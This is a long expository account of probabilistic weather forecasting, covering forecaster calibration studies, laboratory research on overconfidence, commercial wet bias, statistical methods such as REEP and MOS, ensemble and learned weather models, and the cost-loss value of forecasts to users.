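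The computer scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. When the forecasters saw a computed forecast that differed from their own, they changed theirs only a little, moving on average 18 percent of the way towards it in Great Falls and 20 percent in Seattle. A forecaster who had said 30 percent and then saw a computed forecast of 80 percent would on average have ended at about 40. The revised forecasts scored very slightly better than the first ones in Great Falls and very slightly worse in Seattle.

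The Great Falls forecasters should have moved further. For any two forecasts a and b and an outcome x,

((a + b)/2 − x)² = ½(a − x)² + ½(b − x)² − ¼(a − b)²

A forecast halfway between two others has a Brier score equal to their average score minus a quarter of the average squared distance between them. Because the computer had the better score in Great Falls, moving halfway to its forecast every time would have scored better than both the forecasters' first numbers and moving a fifth of the way every time. This is hindsight, since the forecasters could not know that winter's scores in advance. In Seattle, the best distance to move depends on how far apart the forecasts were.

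Murphy and Winkler thought the experiment probably understated the computer's usual influence, because the forecasters always saw its number last. They also noted that the statistical method did not yet handle local effects such as mountains well. These effects matter a great deal at both offices, so a forecaster who knew of this weakness had good reason to trust his own judgment.

In 1984, Murphy and Brown compared the human and computed forecasts in routine use. For rain 12 to 24 hours ahead, the human forecasts were generally more skilful, but at 36 to 48 hours the two were about equal. The forecasters could consult the computed forecasts before making their own, so by the second day their extra work added little or no skill. Both kinds of forecast had improved over the previous decade, the computed ones at least as much as the human ones.

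Computed forecasts could also be badly calibrated without human editing. At The Weather Channel, a commercial forecaster that Bickel and Kim studied in 2004–06, staff rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead. The eight-day forecasts gave a 60 percent chance of rain nearly a quarter of the time, but a 50 percent chance fewer than one time in a hundred. Their skill score was −12 percent, so always giving the base rate would have been better. Forecasting eight days ahead is very hard, so a lack of resolution is understandable, but the probabilities should have been closer to the base rate.

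### Overconfidence in the laboratory

Psychologists at the time were finding that most people judged probabilities poorly. In a typical experiment, people answered questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then said how likely they were to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues report 16 of their own experiments, or parts of experiments, of this kind. The share of correct answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, but average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. People's confidence fell far too little as the questions got harder, so they were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

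They did even worse with ranges. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, mostly from Harvard Business School, for ranges that should contain unknown quantities 98 percent of the time. The table compares two of their groups with the weather forecasters, using figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected.

| Who judged | Sets of ranges | Truth inside 50% range | Truth outside widest range | Should be outside |
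|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver forecasters who judged widths | 132 | 45% | 27% | 25% |
| Forecasters in the later experiment | 432 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Harvard students, before training | 1,670 | 33% | 39% | 2% |
| Harvard students, after training | 1,670 | 44% | 23% | 2% |
| Staël von Holstein's forecasters | 1,269 | 27% | 30% | 2% |

The students' 98 percent ranges missed the true value more often than the forecasters' 75 percent temperature ranges did. But working with weather does not guarantee good calibration, as the last row shows. In 1971, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein had 28 participants divide probability among ranges of temperature up to five days ahead and of total rainfall over five days. They were about as overconfident as the students.

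The laboratory questions may also have exaggerated the contrast. Experimenters choose general-knowledge questions and can easily include too many that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, but nobody selects the weather that forecasters must predict. When 150 Israeli students gave probabilities for possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, their 1,921 answers were close to the diagonal on a reliability diagram, although the students had no special training or knowledge of foreign affairs.

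### Why the forecasters did better

The Denver forecasters who judged probabilities were overconfident, but less so than people in many other experiments. Murphy and Winkler attributed the difference to expertise, since most of those people knew little about the subject. Laboratory evidence gives this explanation limited support. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76 percent right and were equally well calibrated on both sets. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, experienced clinical psychologists who judged patients from personality tests were also overconfident, though less so than undergraduates. The St. Louis forecasters were good at point probabilities but poor at area probabilities, which shows that expertise in a subject does not make every probability about it reliable.

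Practice at a particular kind of forecast fits the St. Louis results better, and also fits the quick progress of the western stations in 1965–66. But practice cannot be the whole explanation either, because the two Denver forecasters who judged widths did well at a task that was new to them.

Weather forecasters also learn within a day or so whether they were right, but this helps only if someone tallies how often forecasts at each probability came true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people do not naturally group events by the probability they gave them, so they never notice when only half of their 90 percent predictions come true. Memory makes this worse. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people later remembered giving events that happened higher probabilities than they actually had, and events that did not happen lower ones.

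Two studies suggest that learning outcomes quickly is not enough. One expert predicted attendance for 175 films or double features over more than a year and learned each result, but his calibration improved only in the first few days. In a production-planning game, 32 graduate students made predictions one to three simulated days ahead and did not improve over 17 of those days.

Feedback through scores and tallies has much better experimental support. In 1958, Joe and Pauline Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. Thirteen were better calibrated on the last day than on the first, and the average error fell by 48 percent. The average error rose by 36 percent among six people who saw only a tally of their answers, without learning which were right. The Harvard students in the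 table also improved after receiving a detailed report on their results and advice to widen their ranges, though they remained far too confident.

Skills learned this way may not carry over to other questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. Weather forecasters largely avoid the problem of transfer because they usually answer the same question every day.

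Computed guidance explains little of the forecasters' success, at least in the early 1970s. The Great Falls and Seattle forecasters scored almost the same before they saw it as afterwards, and Hallenbeck's forecasts were fairly well calibrated in 1920, without a computer. The most likely main cause seems to be that forecasters repeatedly made the same kind of forecast and had a record of how each turned out. But the evidence that feedback works comes from laboratories. None of these field experiments gave scores to some forecasters and withheld them from others, so they cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of practice, expertise or who becomes a forecaster.

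### Wet bias

Experienced forecasters can still give poor probabilities if they have a reason to. Commercial forecasters have often overstated low chances of rain, a habit known as wet bias. Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 rain forecasts from The Weather Channel's website for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated. But rain followed only 5.5 percent of the 4,930 same-day forecasts that gave a 20 percent chance.

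This is even stranger because the company defined its twelve-hour probability as the highest probability for any single hour, which usually understates the chance of rain over the whole period.

Bickel and Kim suspected the editing software. The company's forecasters changed probabilities indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". The software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fit the new words. Any probability below 30 percent counted as dry, so the software apparently treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent. That could easily make the low probabilities imprecise, but it does not obviously explain why so many of them were too high.

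Incentives do explain why the forecasts were biased towards rain. Viewers may take a 5 percent chance of rain to mean it will stay dry and get angry when it rains, but few complain about an unexpectedly dry afternoon. Bruce Rose, the Weather Channel meteorologist who had explained the company's methods to Bickel and Kim, later told the writer Nate Silver that with no bias towards rain, "we are in trouble." Government forecasters may have felt some of the same pressure, which Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested as a reason for the high rain probabilities at Salt Lake City.

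Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5 percent but forecasts 20 percent adds 0.0225 to his expected penalty. Replacing The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 20 percent with 5.5 percent would have improved its overall Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089, and its skill score from 36 to 40 percent. A strictly proper score rewards that correction, but a company that depends on its audience may lose more from angry viewers than it gains from a better score.

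Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, used a much larger sample of almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts had a skill score of 47 percent in the cooler half of the year and 36 percent in the warmer half, compared with 42 and 33 percent for The Weather Channel's. The Weather Service's probabilities were on average 2 to 3 percentage points too low. Part of this bias is probably an artefact, because the Weather Service's web page did not display chances of 0 percent and rarely displayed 10 percent, and the researchers counted every blank as 0.

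The Weather Channel's next-day probabilities were about 3 points too high on average in the cooler months and less than 1 point too high in the warmer ones. Bickel and colleagues found that rain followed 17 percent of the channel's 20 percent forecasts in both the Northeast and the Southeast. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 5.5 percent, because it combines forecasts for one to nine days ahead and leaves out same-day forecasts, where the earlier study found the large bias.

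## Probabilities from statistics, numerical models and learned models

From 1972, computers sent forecasters across the United States rain probabilities produced in two steps. A numerical weather model first used the laws of physics to calculate how wind, pressure and moisture would change, which gave a single forecast without probabilities. A statistical equation then turned that forecast into a chance of rain. The early models could not predict local rain on their own. In the mid-1960s the Weather Bureau's main model calculated the weather at points about 340 kilometres apart over the United States, so a city and its suburbs could fall between two of them.

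### Regression on yes-or-no outcomes

Regression fits an equation to past records so that it predicts one quantity from others with the smallest average squared error. To estimate the chance of rain, a meteorologist records each past period as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, then fits the equation to those values as if they were temperatures. Robert Miller of the Travelers Research Center named this method Regression Estimation of Event Probabilities (REEP) in 1964. Glahn (2022), in *50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory*, points out that Iver Lund had published the method in 1955, and suspects that Miller gets the credit partly because he gave it an acronym.

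Suppose the only predictor is whether the weather model forecast a relative humidity of at least 70 percent. For the humid occasions, REEP fits the single number with the smallest total squared distance from the outcomes, coded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. That number is the average of the outcomes, which is the share of humid occasions with rain. If it rained on 3 of 10 humid occasions, REEP gives 0.3.

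The squared error in this calculation is the Brier score, so REEP finds the equation of its kind with the best Brier score on the past records. Meteorologists usually report the fit as a "reduction of variance", which equals the skill score against the base rate of those records.

Dallavalle (2005), in *Probabilistic Forecasting in Practice*, a set of course notes from the National Weather Service, gives this equation for rain 12 to 24 hours ahead:

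chance of rain = −0.234 + 0.007H + 0.478B

Here H is the forecast humidity in percent, and B is 1 if H is at least 70 and 0 otherwise.

| Forecast humidity | Chance of rain from the equation |
|---|---|
| 20% | −9% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 69% | 25% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 100% | 94% |

The jump at 70 percent improves the fit. Humidity alone reduces the variance by 36.5 percent, the yes-or-no predictor alone by 42.4 percent, and the two together by 44.9 percent.

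Below a humidity of about 33 percent, the equation gives a negative chance of rain. Any sloping line eventually passes below 0 in one direction and above 1 in the other, and least squares does not prevent this within the range of real weather. The Weather Service changed negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This can only improve the Brier score, because 0 is closer than −0.09 to both possible outcomes. But Glahn (2014), in *A Non-Symmetric Logit Model and Grouped Predictand Category Development*, objects that it can produce many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which imply more certainty than the evidence justifies. He adds that the effect may be small in practice, since published forecasts are often given in steps of 5 or 10 percent.

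Logistic regression avoids the problem by bending the line into an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

where x is the predictor and a and b are the numbers to fit. Meteorologists knew of this model by 1967. However, no formula gives the best a and b directly, so a computer has to approach them by repeated approximation, as Glahn, in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, explains. Ordinary regression needs only one pass, which mattered when programs travelled across Washington as boxes of punched cards on the afternoon bus and the results came back the next morning.

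Dallavalle fits the chance that precipitation at Peoria, Illinois, will be frozen, given the forecast temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. A straight line gives 135 percent at −23°C and −43 percent at 17°C, and reduces the variance by 61 percent. An S-shaped transformation of the temperature reduces it by 72 percent.

Logistic regression shares REEP's other fault, which is that equations fitted separately for different thresholds can contradict each other. If a meteorologist fits one equation for "more than 1 inch of snow" and another for "more than 2 inches", the forecast can give the deeper snowfall the higher probability. In 2009 Daniel Wilks proposed preventing this by fitting a single logistic equation with the threshold as a predictor. Glahn tried several versions on rainfall at 24 stations in the Pacific Northwest. The computer had chosen the coefficients by their logarithmic score,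 which did not always give the best Brier score, but Glahn found the differences trivial. The choice between the two scores seems to matter less for fitting an ordinary rain equation than the dispute over them suggests.

Computers also made it easy to try too many predictors. A program could screen a hundred or more, add the one that reduced the variance most, then the next, and stop when the gain fell below a set amount. In an early study of rain in the Mississippi Delta, Glahn had only 184 cases, and his equations performed poorly on new data. Meteorologists therefore fitted an equation to "dependent" data and tested it on "independent" data. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, regretted that his colleagues had begun to say "training data" instead of "dependent data", and blamed the influence of neural networks.

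### Perfect prog

An equation that predicts rain from current observations alone is of little use beyond the first few hours, because the weather moves. William Klein, a Weather Bureau meteorologist, instead fitted equations that related the weather on the ground to the observed state of the upper air at about the same time. To make a forecast, he put the predicted state of the upper air into the same equations. Meteorologists call this method "perfect prog" because it treats the upper-air forecast, or prognosis, as if it were perfect.

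Klein's first test showed how much depends on that assumption. In 1948 he used maps of the air about three kilometres up to predict five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. He got the right category about two thirds of the time with observed maps. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, he got it right only about a quarter of the time, less often than the official forecaster did.

Perfect prog equations need only weather observations, which go back decades, and they can use a better weather model as soon as one arrives. In March 1970 the Weather Bureau connected Klein's temperature equations to a newer model without changing the equations. The forecasts improved, becoming about as accurate as the national temperature forecasts that staff prepared by hand, and replaced those two weeks later.

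For probabilities, though, the method has a serious flaw. Suppose it rains 80 percent of the time when the air is humid and 10 percent of the time when it is dry. A perfect prog equation gives an 80 percent chance of rain whenever the model predicts humid air. If the model is right about humid air 95 percent of the time at one day ahead, the true chance is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5%

If the numerical model is right only 60 percent of the time at five days ahead, the true chance is 52 percent, but the equation still gives 80 percent. Glahn reports that, in practice, perfect prog rain probabilities varied about as much at long lead times as at short ones, when they should have moved towards the base rate.

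### Model output statistics

The remedy was to fit the equations to the model's forecasts instead of to observations of the atmosphere. Glahn and his colleague Dale Lowry named this method model output statistics (MOS) in 1969 and described it in full in 1972. For rain, the method has five steps.

1. Save the model's forecasts every day for at least a season, including humidity, rainfall and wind at each lead time.
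2. Pair each saved forecast with the rain gauge reading for the period it covered, recorded as 1 or 0.
3. Fit a separate equation for each lead time and season, either for one station or for a group of similar stations.
4. Check the equation on later forecasts that played no part in the fitting.
5. Each day, put the new model forecast into the equation to get a probability.

In the humidity example, the records would show rain after 76.5 percent of the humid forecasts made one day ahead and 52 percent of those made five days ahead. The equations would therefore allow for the model's errors without anyone measuring them separately. The equations would also correct for a model that always predicted too much humidity.

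The first MOS forecasts, in June 1968, were of surface wind at 105 stations in the eastern United States. Rain probabilities followed in February 1969. Because they had little data, Glahn and Lowry pooled data from 80 stations and used the same equations for all of them. On 1 January 1972, nationwide MOS rain probabilities replaced those that forecasters at the National Meteorological Center had prepared by hand. In a year of tests, the computed forecasts had a better Brier skill score than the Center's. According to Glahn, they were also about as good as the local offices' forecasts, except in the first forecast period.

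Pooling has a cost, because an equation that serves a whole region cannot allow for every local hill and coast. But a single station may have too few rainy days to fit an equation safely. Dallavalle gives later examples of both kinds for Baltimore. The regional equation uses five predictors and 11,286 cases and reduces the variance by 61.7 percent. The local one has only 361 cases, 84 of them with rain, and a single predictor, which is 1 if the model forecasts at least 0.05 inch at all the surrounding grid points, 0 if it does so at none of them, and in between otherwise:

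chance of rain = 0.014 + 0.987 × predictor

It reduces the variance by 63.9 percent, which looks slightly better. However, it gives a 100.1 percent chance of rain whenever the predictor is 1, and 84 rainy periods at one airport are too few to justify that much confidence.

Machine learning researchers would call MOS supervised learning. A program receives examples with known answers, adjusts an equation to reduce a measure of error, and applies the equation to new cases. Its output is a probability because the answers are ones and zeros and the measure of error is strictly proper. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (Bröcker, 2018) describes the task in these terms. The program chooses coefficients by optimising a score over training data, with a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting. To choose the size of the penalty, it estimates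 how well the equation would predict each case if that case were left out of the training data. Meteorologists had tried early neural networks, under the name "adaptive logic", on the same kind of yes-or-no question by 1964.

MOS was also subject to what machine learning researchers now call distribution shift, in which new cases differ from the training data. In October 1969, the Weather Bureau changed how its main model handled moisture, and the model's forecasts became too dry over the eastern states. The MOS equations were based on forecasts from the older version, so their rain probabilities were too low. In December, Glahn's group removed that model's predictors and used only those from a simpler one. The replacement equations fitted less well and gave a narrower range of probabilities. The group later left all the 1970 data out of its summer equations. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still lists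 model changes among the method's limitations, since every significant change to a weather model requires new equations and a new set of past forecasts.

### Forecasting the uncertainty itself

An MOS equation gives the same probability for two days if its predictors have the same values, even when the weather on one day is much less predictable. Small errors in the observations sometimes barely affect the forecast and sometimes change it completely within days. Forecasters need to use the weather model itself to calculate how the errors grow in order to tell such days apart.

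Edward Epstein proposed a way to do this in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). He assumed that the atmosphere follows fixed laws but that its starting state is known only as a range of possibilities, some more likely than others. An equation describes how this probability distribution changes over time, but nobody can solve it exactly for anything as complicated as the atmosphere. Epstein therefore forecast a summary of the distribution, consisting of the mean and variance of each variable in the model and the covariances, which measure how the variables' errors vary together (Lewis, 2014, *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*).

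A very simple equation shows why the spread matters even to someone who only wants the average. Suppose a quantity x grows at the rate x². If x is uncertain, with mean m and variance v, then the mean grows at the rate

dm/dt = m² + v

An ordinary forecast starts from the best estimate, m, and leaves out v, so it falls behind the true average from the start. The variance in turn grows at the rate

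dv/dt = 4mv + 2s

where s measures how lopsided the distribution is. The equation for s would need a fourth quantity, and so on without end. Epstein stopped the chain at the variances and covariances by approximating what came after them.

Forecasting the means, variances and covariances still took too much computation to be practical. A model with n variables has n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With 1,000 variables, that makes 501,500 quantities to forecast instead of 1,000. With a million variables, it makes about 500 billion.

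Epstein checked his results with a cruder method. He drew many starting states at random, ran an ordinary forecast from each, and calculated the averages and variances of the results. When Wilks reread the paper decades later, he was surprised to find that weather services now use essentially this method, and he concluded that Epstein appeared to have invented ensemble forecasting.

In 1974 the atmospheric scientist Cecil Leith studied how well this random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, would forecast in its own right. The method needs few runs to estimate the average. If the runs and the real weather are all independent draws from the same distribution with variance v, the average of M runs has an expected squared error of v(1 + 1/M). This error is 2v for one run and 1.125v for eight, and would be v for infinitely many. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one,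 whereas Epstein's equations could multiply the computation by hundreds or thousands.

### Ensembles and their corrections

The UK Met Office began its first real-time monthly ensemble forecast on 15 September 1985. James Murphy, in *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s*, recalls that its seven runs started from successive estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Four runs developed one pressure pattern over the Pacific and North America, and the other three developed a different one. From 1992, weather centres in Europe and the United States routinely ran ensembles for forecasts up to about ten days ahead.

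The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the runs in which the event happens. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the estimated chance of rain is 30 percent. If the model were perfect and the starting states covered the real uncertainty, this estimate would be good except for random error from the limited number of runs. When the true probability is p, counting M independent runs adds p(1 − p)/M to the expected Brier score. For a 30 percent chance, that is 0.021 with 10 runs and 0.004 with 50. Even with 50 runs, an event with a 2 percent chance appears in none of them more than a third of the time, and counting then gives it a probability of zero.

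More runs do not remove errors that all the runs share. If a model produces drizzle too easily, it will do so in nearly every run. A model also calculates rain for a whole grid square, which is more likely to get some rain than a single gauge inside it. The runs usually resemble one another too closely, because they start from different states but use the same imperfect equations, and this makes the probabilities overconfident. Faults like these explain how the raw European ensemble could score worse than the base rate at Niamey.

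Weather centres reduce the last problem by adding random changes to the model's equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) randomly strengthens or weakens the effect of processes too small for the model to represent, such as individual clouds. Tim Palmer, a physicist who worked there for many years, recalls in *The primacy of doubt* (2017) that this extended skilful probability forecasts of tropical rain by about four days and raised the model's scores at least as much as any other change. He also wanted centres to drop the separate high-resolution forecast they ran alongside the ensemble, because forecasters trusted it too much when the two disagreed.

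Statistical correction deals with the remaining faults, much as MOS did for single forecasts. Gneiting (2005) proposed a version called ensemble model output statistics. For temperature, it produces a bell-shaped distribution whose centre is a weighted sum of the runs and whose variance depends on how much the runs differ. It uses the weights that give the lowest continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on past forecasts. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

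Roulin and Vannitsem (2012), in *Post-processing of ensemble precipitation predictions with extended logistic regressions based on hindcasts*, corrected rain forecasts with Wilks's form of logistic regression. They fitted it to forecasts that the current model had made for past dates, within a moving five-week window. The correction improved the CRPS for the first two forecast days in winter and the first five or six in summer.

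Glahn complained in 2004 that enthusiasm for ensembles was making people forget the other ways to produce probabilities. His complaint had merit, since MOS could produce calibrated rain probabilities from a single model run in the 1970s, while a raw ensemble of 50 runs often cannot. But MOS estimates how uncertain forecasts have been on average, while an ensemble can show that today's forecast is unusually uncertain. Correcting an ensemble statistically uses both kinds of information.

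### Learned weather models and the problem of blur

A learned weather model replaces most or all of the physical equations with a neural network that learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Many are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the weather since 1940. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was one of the first to rival the best physical models. It beat ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

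GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, as REEP does, but the result is quite different. Suppose a storm will bring 40 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 millimetres in both towns, which will not happen. As the lead time grows, a network trained in this way averages over more possible outcomes, so its maps become smooth and its storms too weak.

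For a yes-or-no event, the average outcome is the event's probability, which is all a forecaster can usefully state. The average of many possible weather maps, however, leaves out how they differ and may not resemble any of them.

Klein and his colleagues had the same problem in 1959, when their regression equations predicted extreme temperatures less often than they occurred. They "inflated" the forecasts by dividing each one's distance from the mean by the correlation between forecast and outcome. This restores the missing extremes but makes the forecasts less accurate. With a correlation of 0.7, it raises the mean squared error from 51 to 60 percent of the temperature's variance. No adjustment can make single-value forecasts both as variable as real weather and as accurate as forecasts of the average outcome.

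### Learned ensembles

An ensemble avoids this conflict, since each run can look like real weather while their average remains accurate. The CRPS gives a network a reason to produce one. For an ensemble, the score is

CRPS = (average distance from the runs to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two runs)

where the second average includes each run paired with itself. For the runs of 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the outcome of 21 discussed earlier, this gives 5/3 − 8/9 = 7/9, the same as adding up the Brier scores. The first term favours runs close to the outcome, and the second favours runs that differ from one another. In the storm example, two runs that predict 20 millimetres in both towns score 20 in each. If one run instead puts the storm over the first town and the other puts it over the second, the score is 10 in each, so a network trained on the CRPS learns to keep the two possibilities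 separate.

However, calculating the CRPS separately for each town does not measure whether the runs combine the towns correctly. Suppose one run forecasts 40 millimetres of rain in both towns and the other forecasts none in either. Each town's score is still 10, but the chance of rain in at least one town is now 50 percent instead of 100. As in St. Louis, forecasts for individual points do not determine area probabilities.

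GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, is trained differently. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators, and learns to remove noise added to real weather maps. To make a forecast, it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until it has a plausible state of the global atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process to reach 15 days. Different noise gives a different run. Squared error does not blur the result, because training applies it to many small corrections rather than to the whole forecast at once.

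The developers trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 against ECMWF's physical ensemble. GenCast had a better CRPS than the ensemble for 97.2 percent of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. One 15-day run took about eight minutes on one specialised chip. The result is strong, but the test covered only one year, and GenCast started from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast.

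On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put a learned ensemble into daily use, the ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It had trained the system on a version of the CRPS adjusted for the small number of runs. ECMWF reported that the AIFS ensemble beat its physical ensemble on many measures, including for surface temperature, by up to 20 percent. The learned ensemble uses a coarser grid, with points about 31 kilometres apart instead of 9, and ECMWF kept the physical ensemble running beside it. The learned system still depends on a physical model to combine observations into a starting state and to reconstruct the past weather used in training.

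Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, was also trained on the CRPS at individual locations. To keep the forecasts for different locations consistent, its designers had each run draw one short list of random numbers that alters the network's calculations for the whole globe at once. A change that moves a storm away from one town therefore tends to move it towards another, and the network learned realistic combinations of weather across locations even though its training score didn't measure them directly. Google reported a better CRPS than GenCast's in 99.9 percent of the comparisons, with an average improvement of about 6.5 percent. The average is more useful because a count of wins gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one.

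## What a probability is worth to someone making a decision

A forecast with an excellent score is worth nothing to people who would have done the same thing without it. So to find out what probabilities are worth, meteorologists had to study decisions that depend on the weather. They mostly used a very simple model, called the cost-loss model.

Suppose a builder has just poured concrete. Covering it costs C, whether or not it rains. If he leaves it uncovered and it rains, he loses L, which is more than C.

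| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

If the chance of rain is p, protecting costs C for certain, and not protecting costs pL on average. The builder should therefore protect when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

If covering fresh concrete costs a contractor $100 and rain would ruin $1,000 worth of it, he should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent. Most of those days will stay dry, but covering the concrete still saves him money over time.

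The Swedish meteorologist Ångström had already characterised users of forecasts by this ratio in 1922, according to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994). Wilks credits the modern version to Jack Thompson of the Weather Bureau, who published it in 1950 and developed it in later papers, including one with Brier in 1955.

### Five users of the Philadelphia forecasts

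The table uses the Philadelphia trial's 1,462 forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead to show how much the rule can save. L is 1, so an expense of 90 equals the loss from 90 unprotected rains. One group of users sees the probabilities and protects when the forecast is at least C/L. The other is told only "rain" (a probability of 50 percent or more) or "no rain", and protects when told "rain". The last two columns show the expense of always or never protecting, whichever is cheaper, and the expense with perfect forecasts.

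| C/L | Sees probabilities | Hears "rain" or "no rain" | Ignores forecasts | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 124 | 73 (always protects) | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 134 | 146 (always protects) | 26 |
| 0.2 | 139 | 155 | 262 (never protects) | 52 |
| 0.5 | 218 | 218 | 262 (never protects) | 131 |
| 0.8 | 259 | 281 | 262 (never protects) | 210 |

The builder's C/L is 0.1. With the probabilities, he covers his concrete on the 681 occasions when the forecast is 10 percent or more, which costs 68. Rain falls on uncovered concrete 22 times, which brings his total expense to 90. If he gets only "rain" or "no rain" forecasts, he covers the concrete on 210 occasions, which costs 21, but rain falls on uncovered concrete 113 times, and his total expense is 134.

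At a C/L of 0.5, the two kinds of forecast are equally good because the office and the user have the same cut-off. At 0.8, the yes-or-no forecast is worse than no forecast, because rain followed only 71 percent of the "rain" forecasts, which isn't often enough to justify protection that costs 80 percent of the loss. It is also worse at 0.05, because rain followed 9 percent of the "no rain" forecasts, so this user should have protected even then. Only users with ratios between 0.09 and 0.71 gain by following the yes-or-no forecast. Thompson showed in 1952 that unless yes-or-no forecasts are perfect, they always leave some users worse off than relying on the base rate would.

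Finley's tornado warnings look much better from this point of view. They were worth following for anyone with a ratio between 0.9 and 28 percent, the two frequencies that Köppen had calculated. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* measures a forecast's value as the share of the saving from perfect forecasts that a user obtains. This share is highest for a user whose ratio equals the base rate, where it equals the score that Peirce had proposed in 1884. Finley's score of 0.523 therefore means that his warnings could have given that user 52 percent of the benefit of perfect ones, whereas always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate but provided no benefit.

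Moving the cut-off helps some users but hurts others. If the Philadelphia office had said "rain" at 20 percent or more, the builder would have spent 91, almost as little as with the probabilities. But a user with a ratio of 0.5 would have spent 284, more than the 262 for never protecting. Any cut-off is best only for people with one particular ratio. As Wilks puts it, the forecaster who chooses it is in effect making the users' decisions without knowing their circumstances.

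The forecasters knew the same amount about the weather in every column where users relied on their forecasts. Nelson and Winter (1960) had concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that better communication could make forecasts more valuable without any improvement in skill.

### The Brier score as an average over users

In 1966 Murphy found that the Brier score has a direct meaning in this model. Suppose there are users with every ratio from 0 to 1, all equally common, and each would lose 1 from unprotected rain. They all receive the forecast f. Those with ratios below f protect. They are a share f of the users and pay f/2 each on average, which comes to f²/2. The rest, a share 1 − f, pay 1 each if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. With x equal to 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the average expense is

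f²/2 + x(1 − f) = ½(f − x)² + x/2

The last term, x/2, is what users would pay on average with perfect forecasts. The other term, half the Brier score, is how much imperfect forecasts add to that average. The Brier skill score is therefore the share of the possible saving that users as a whole obtain.

For the Philadelphia probabilities, this share is 39 percent, measured against users who know only the base rate of those two years. For users who follow the yes-or-no forecast, it is 19 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the yes-or-no forecast, because sensible users would learn when to ignore it. If they all knew that rain followed 9 percent of the "no rain" forecasts and 71 percent of the "rain" forecasts, and used those figures as probabilities in their decisions, they would obtain 32 percent.

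These gains look smaller as a share of all the losses at stake. On average, the Philadelphia users spend 14.9 percent of L per forecast with the yes-or-no version and 13.5 percent with the probabilities. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, tested several strategies on National Weather Service forecasts and also found only small average differences for forecasts of up to about two days. He added that small percentages still mattered, since protectable weather losses in the United States were over $5 billion a year. Some users also save much more than the average, such as the builder, who saves a third of his expense.

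Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, though. Richardson lists ratios from several studies, all far below 0.5: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The Brier skill score can therefore badly understate the value of forecasts of rare events. In Richardson's example, European ensemble forecasts gave the probability, five days ahead, of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened on about 2 percent of occasions. Their Brier skill score was only 0.06, but users with low ratios could obtain up to about 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts.

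In 1977 Murphy compared the kinds of forecast for each user separately. He showed that completely reliable probabilities are worth more than both categorical forecasts and the base rate, whatever the user's ratio C/L, although Wilks's example gives a tie at the ratio that matches the categorical forecaster's cut-off. A user with probabilities can imitate the categorical forecast by protecting at 50 percent, or imitate the base rate by ignoring the number, so a free choice of threshold cannot make him worse off. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is C/L. Whether the categorical forecast or the base rate is better depends on the user, as the Philadelphia table shows.

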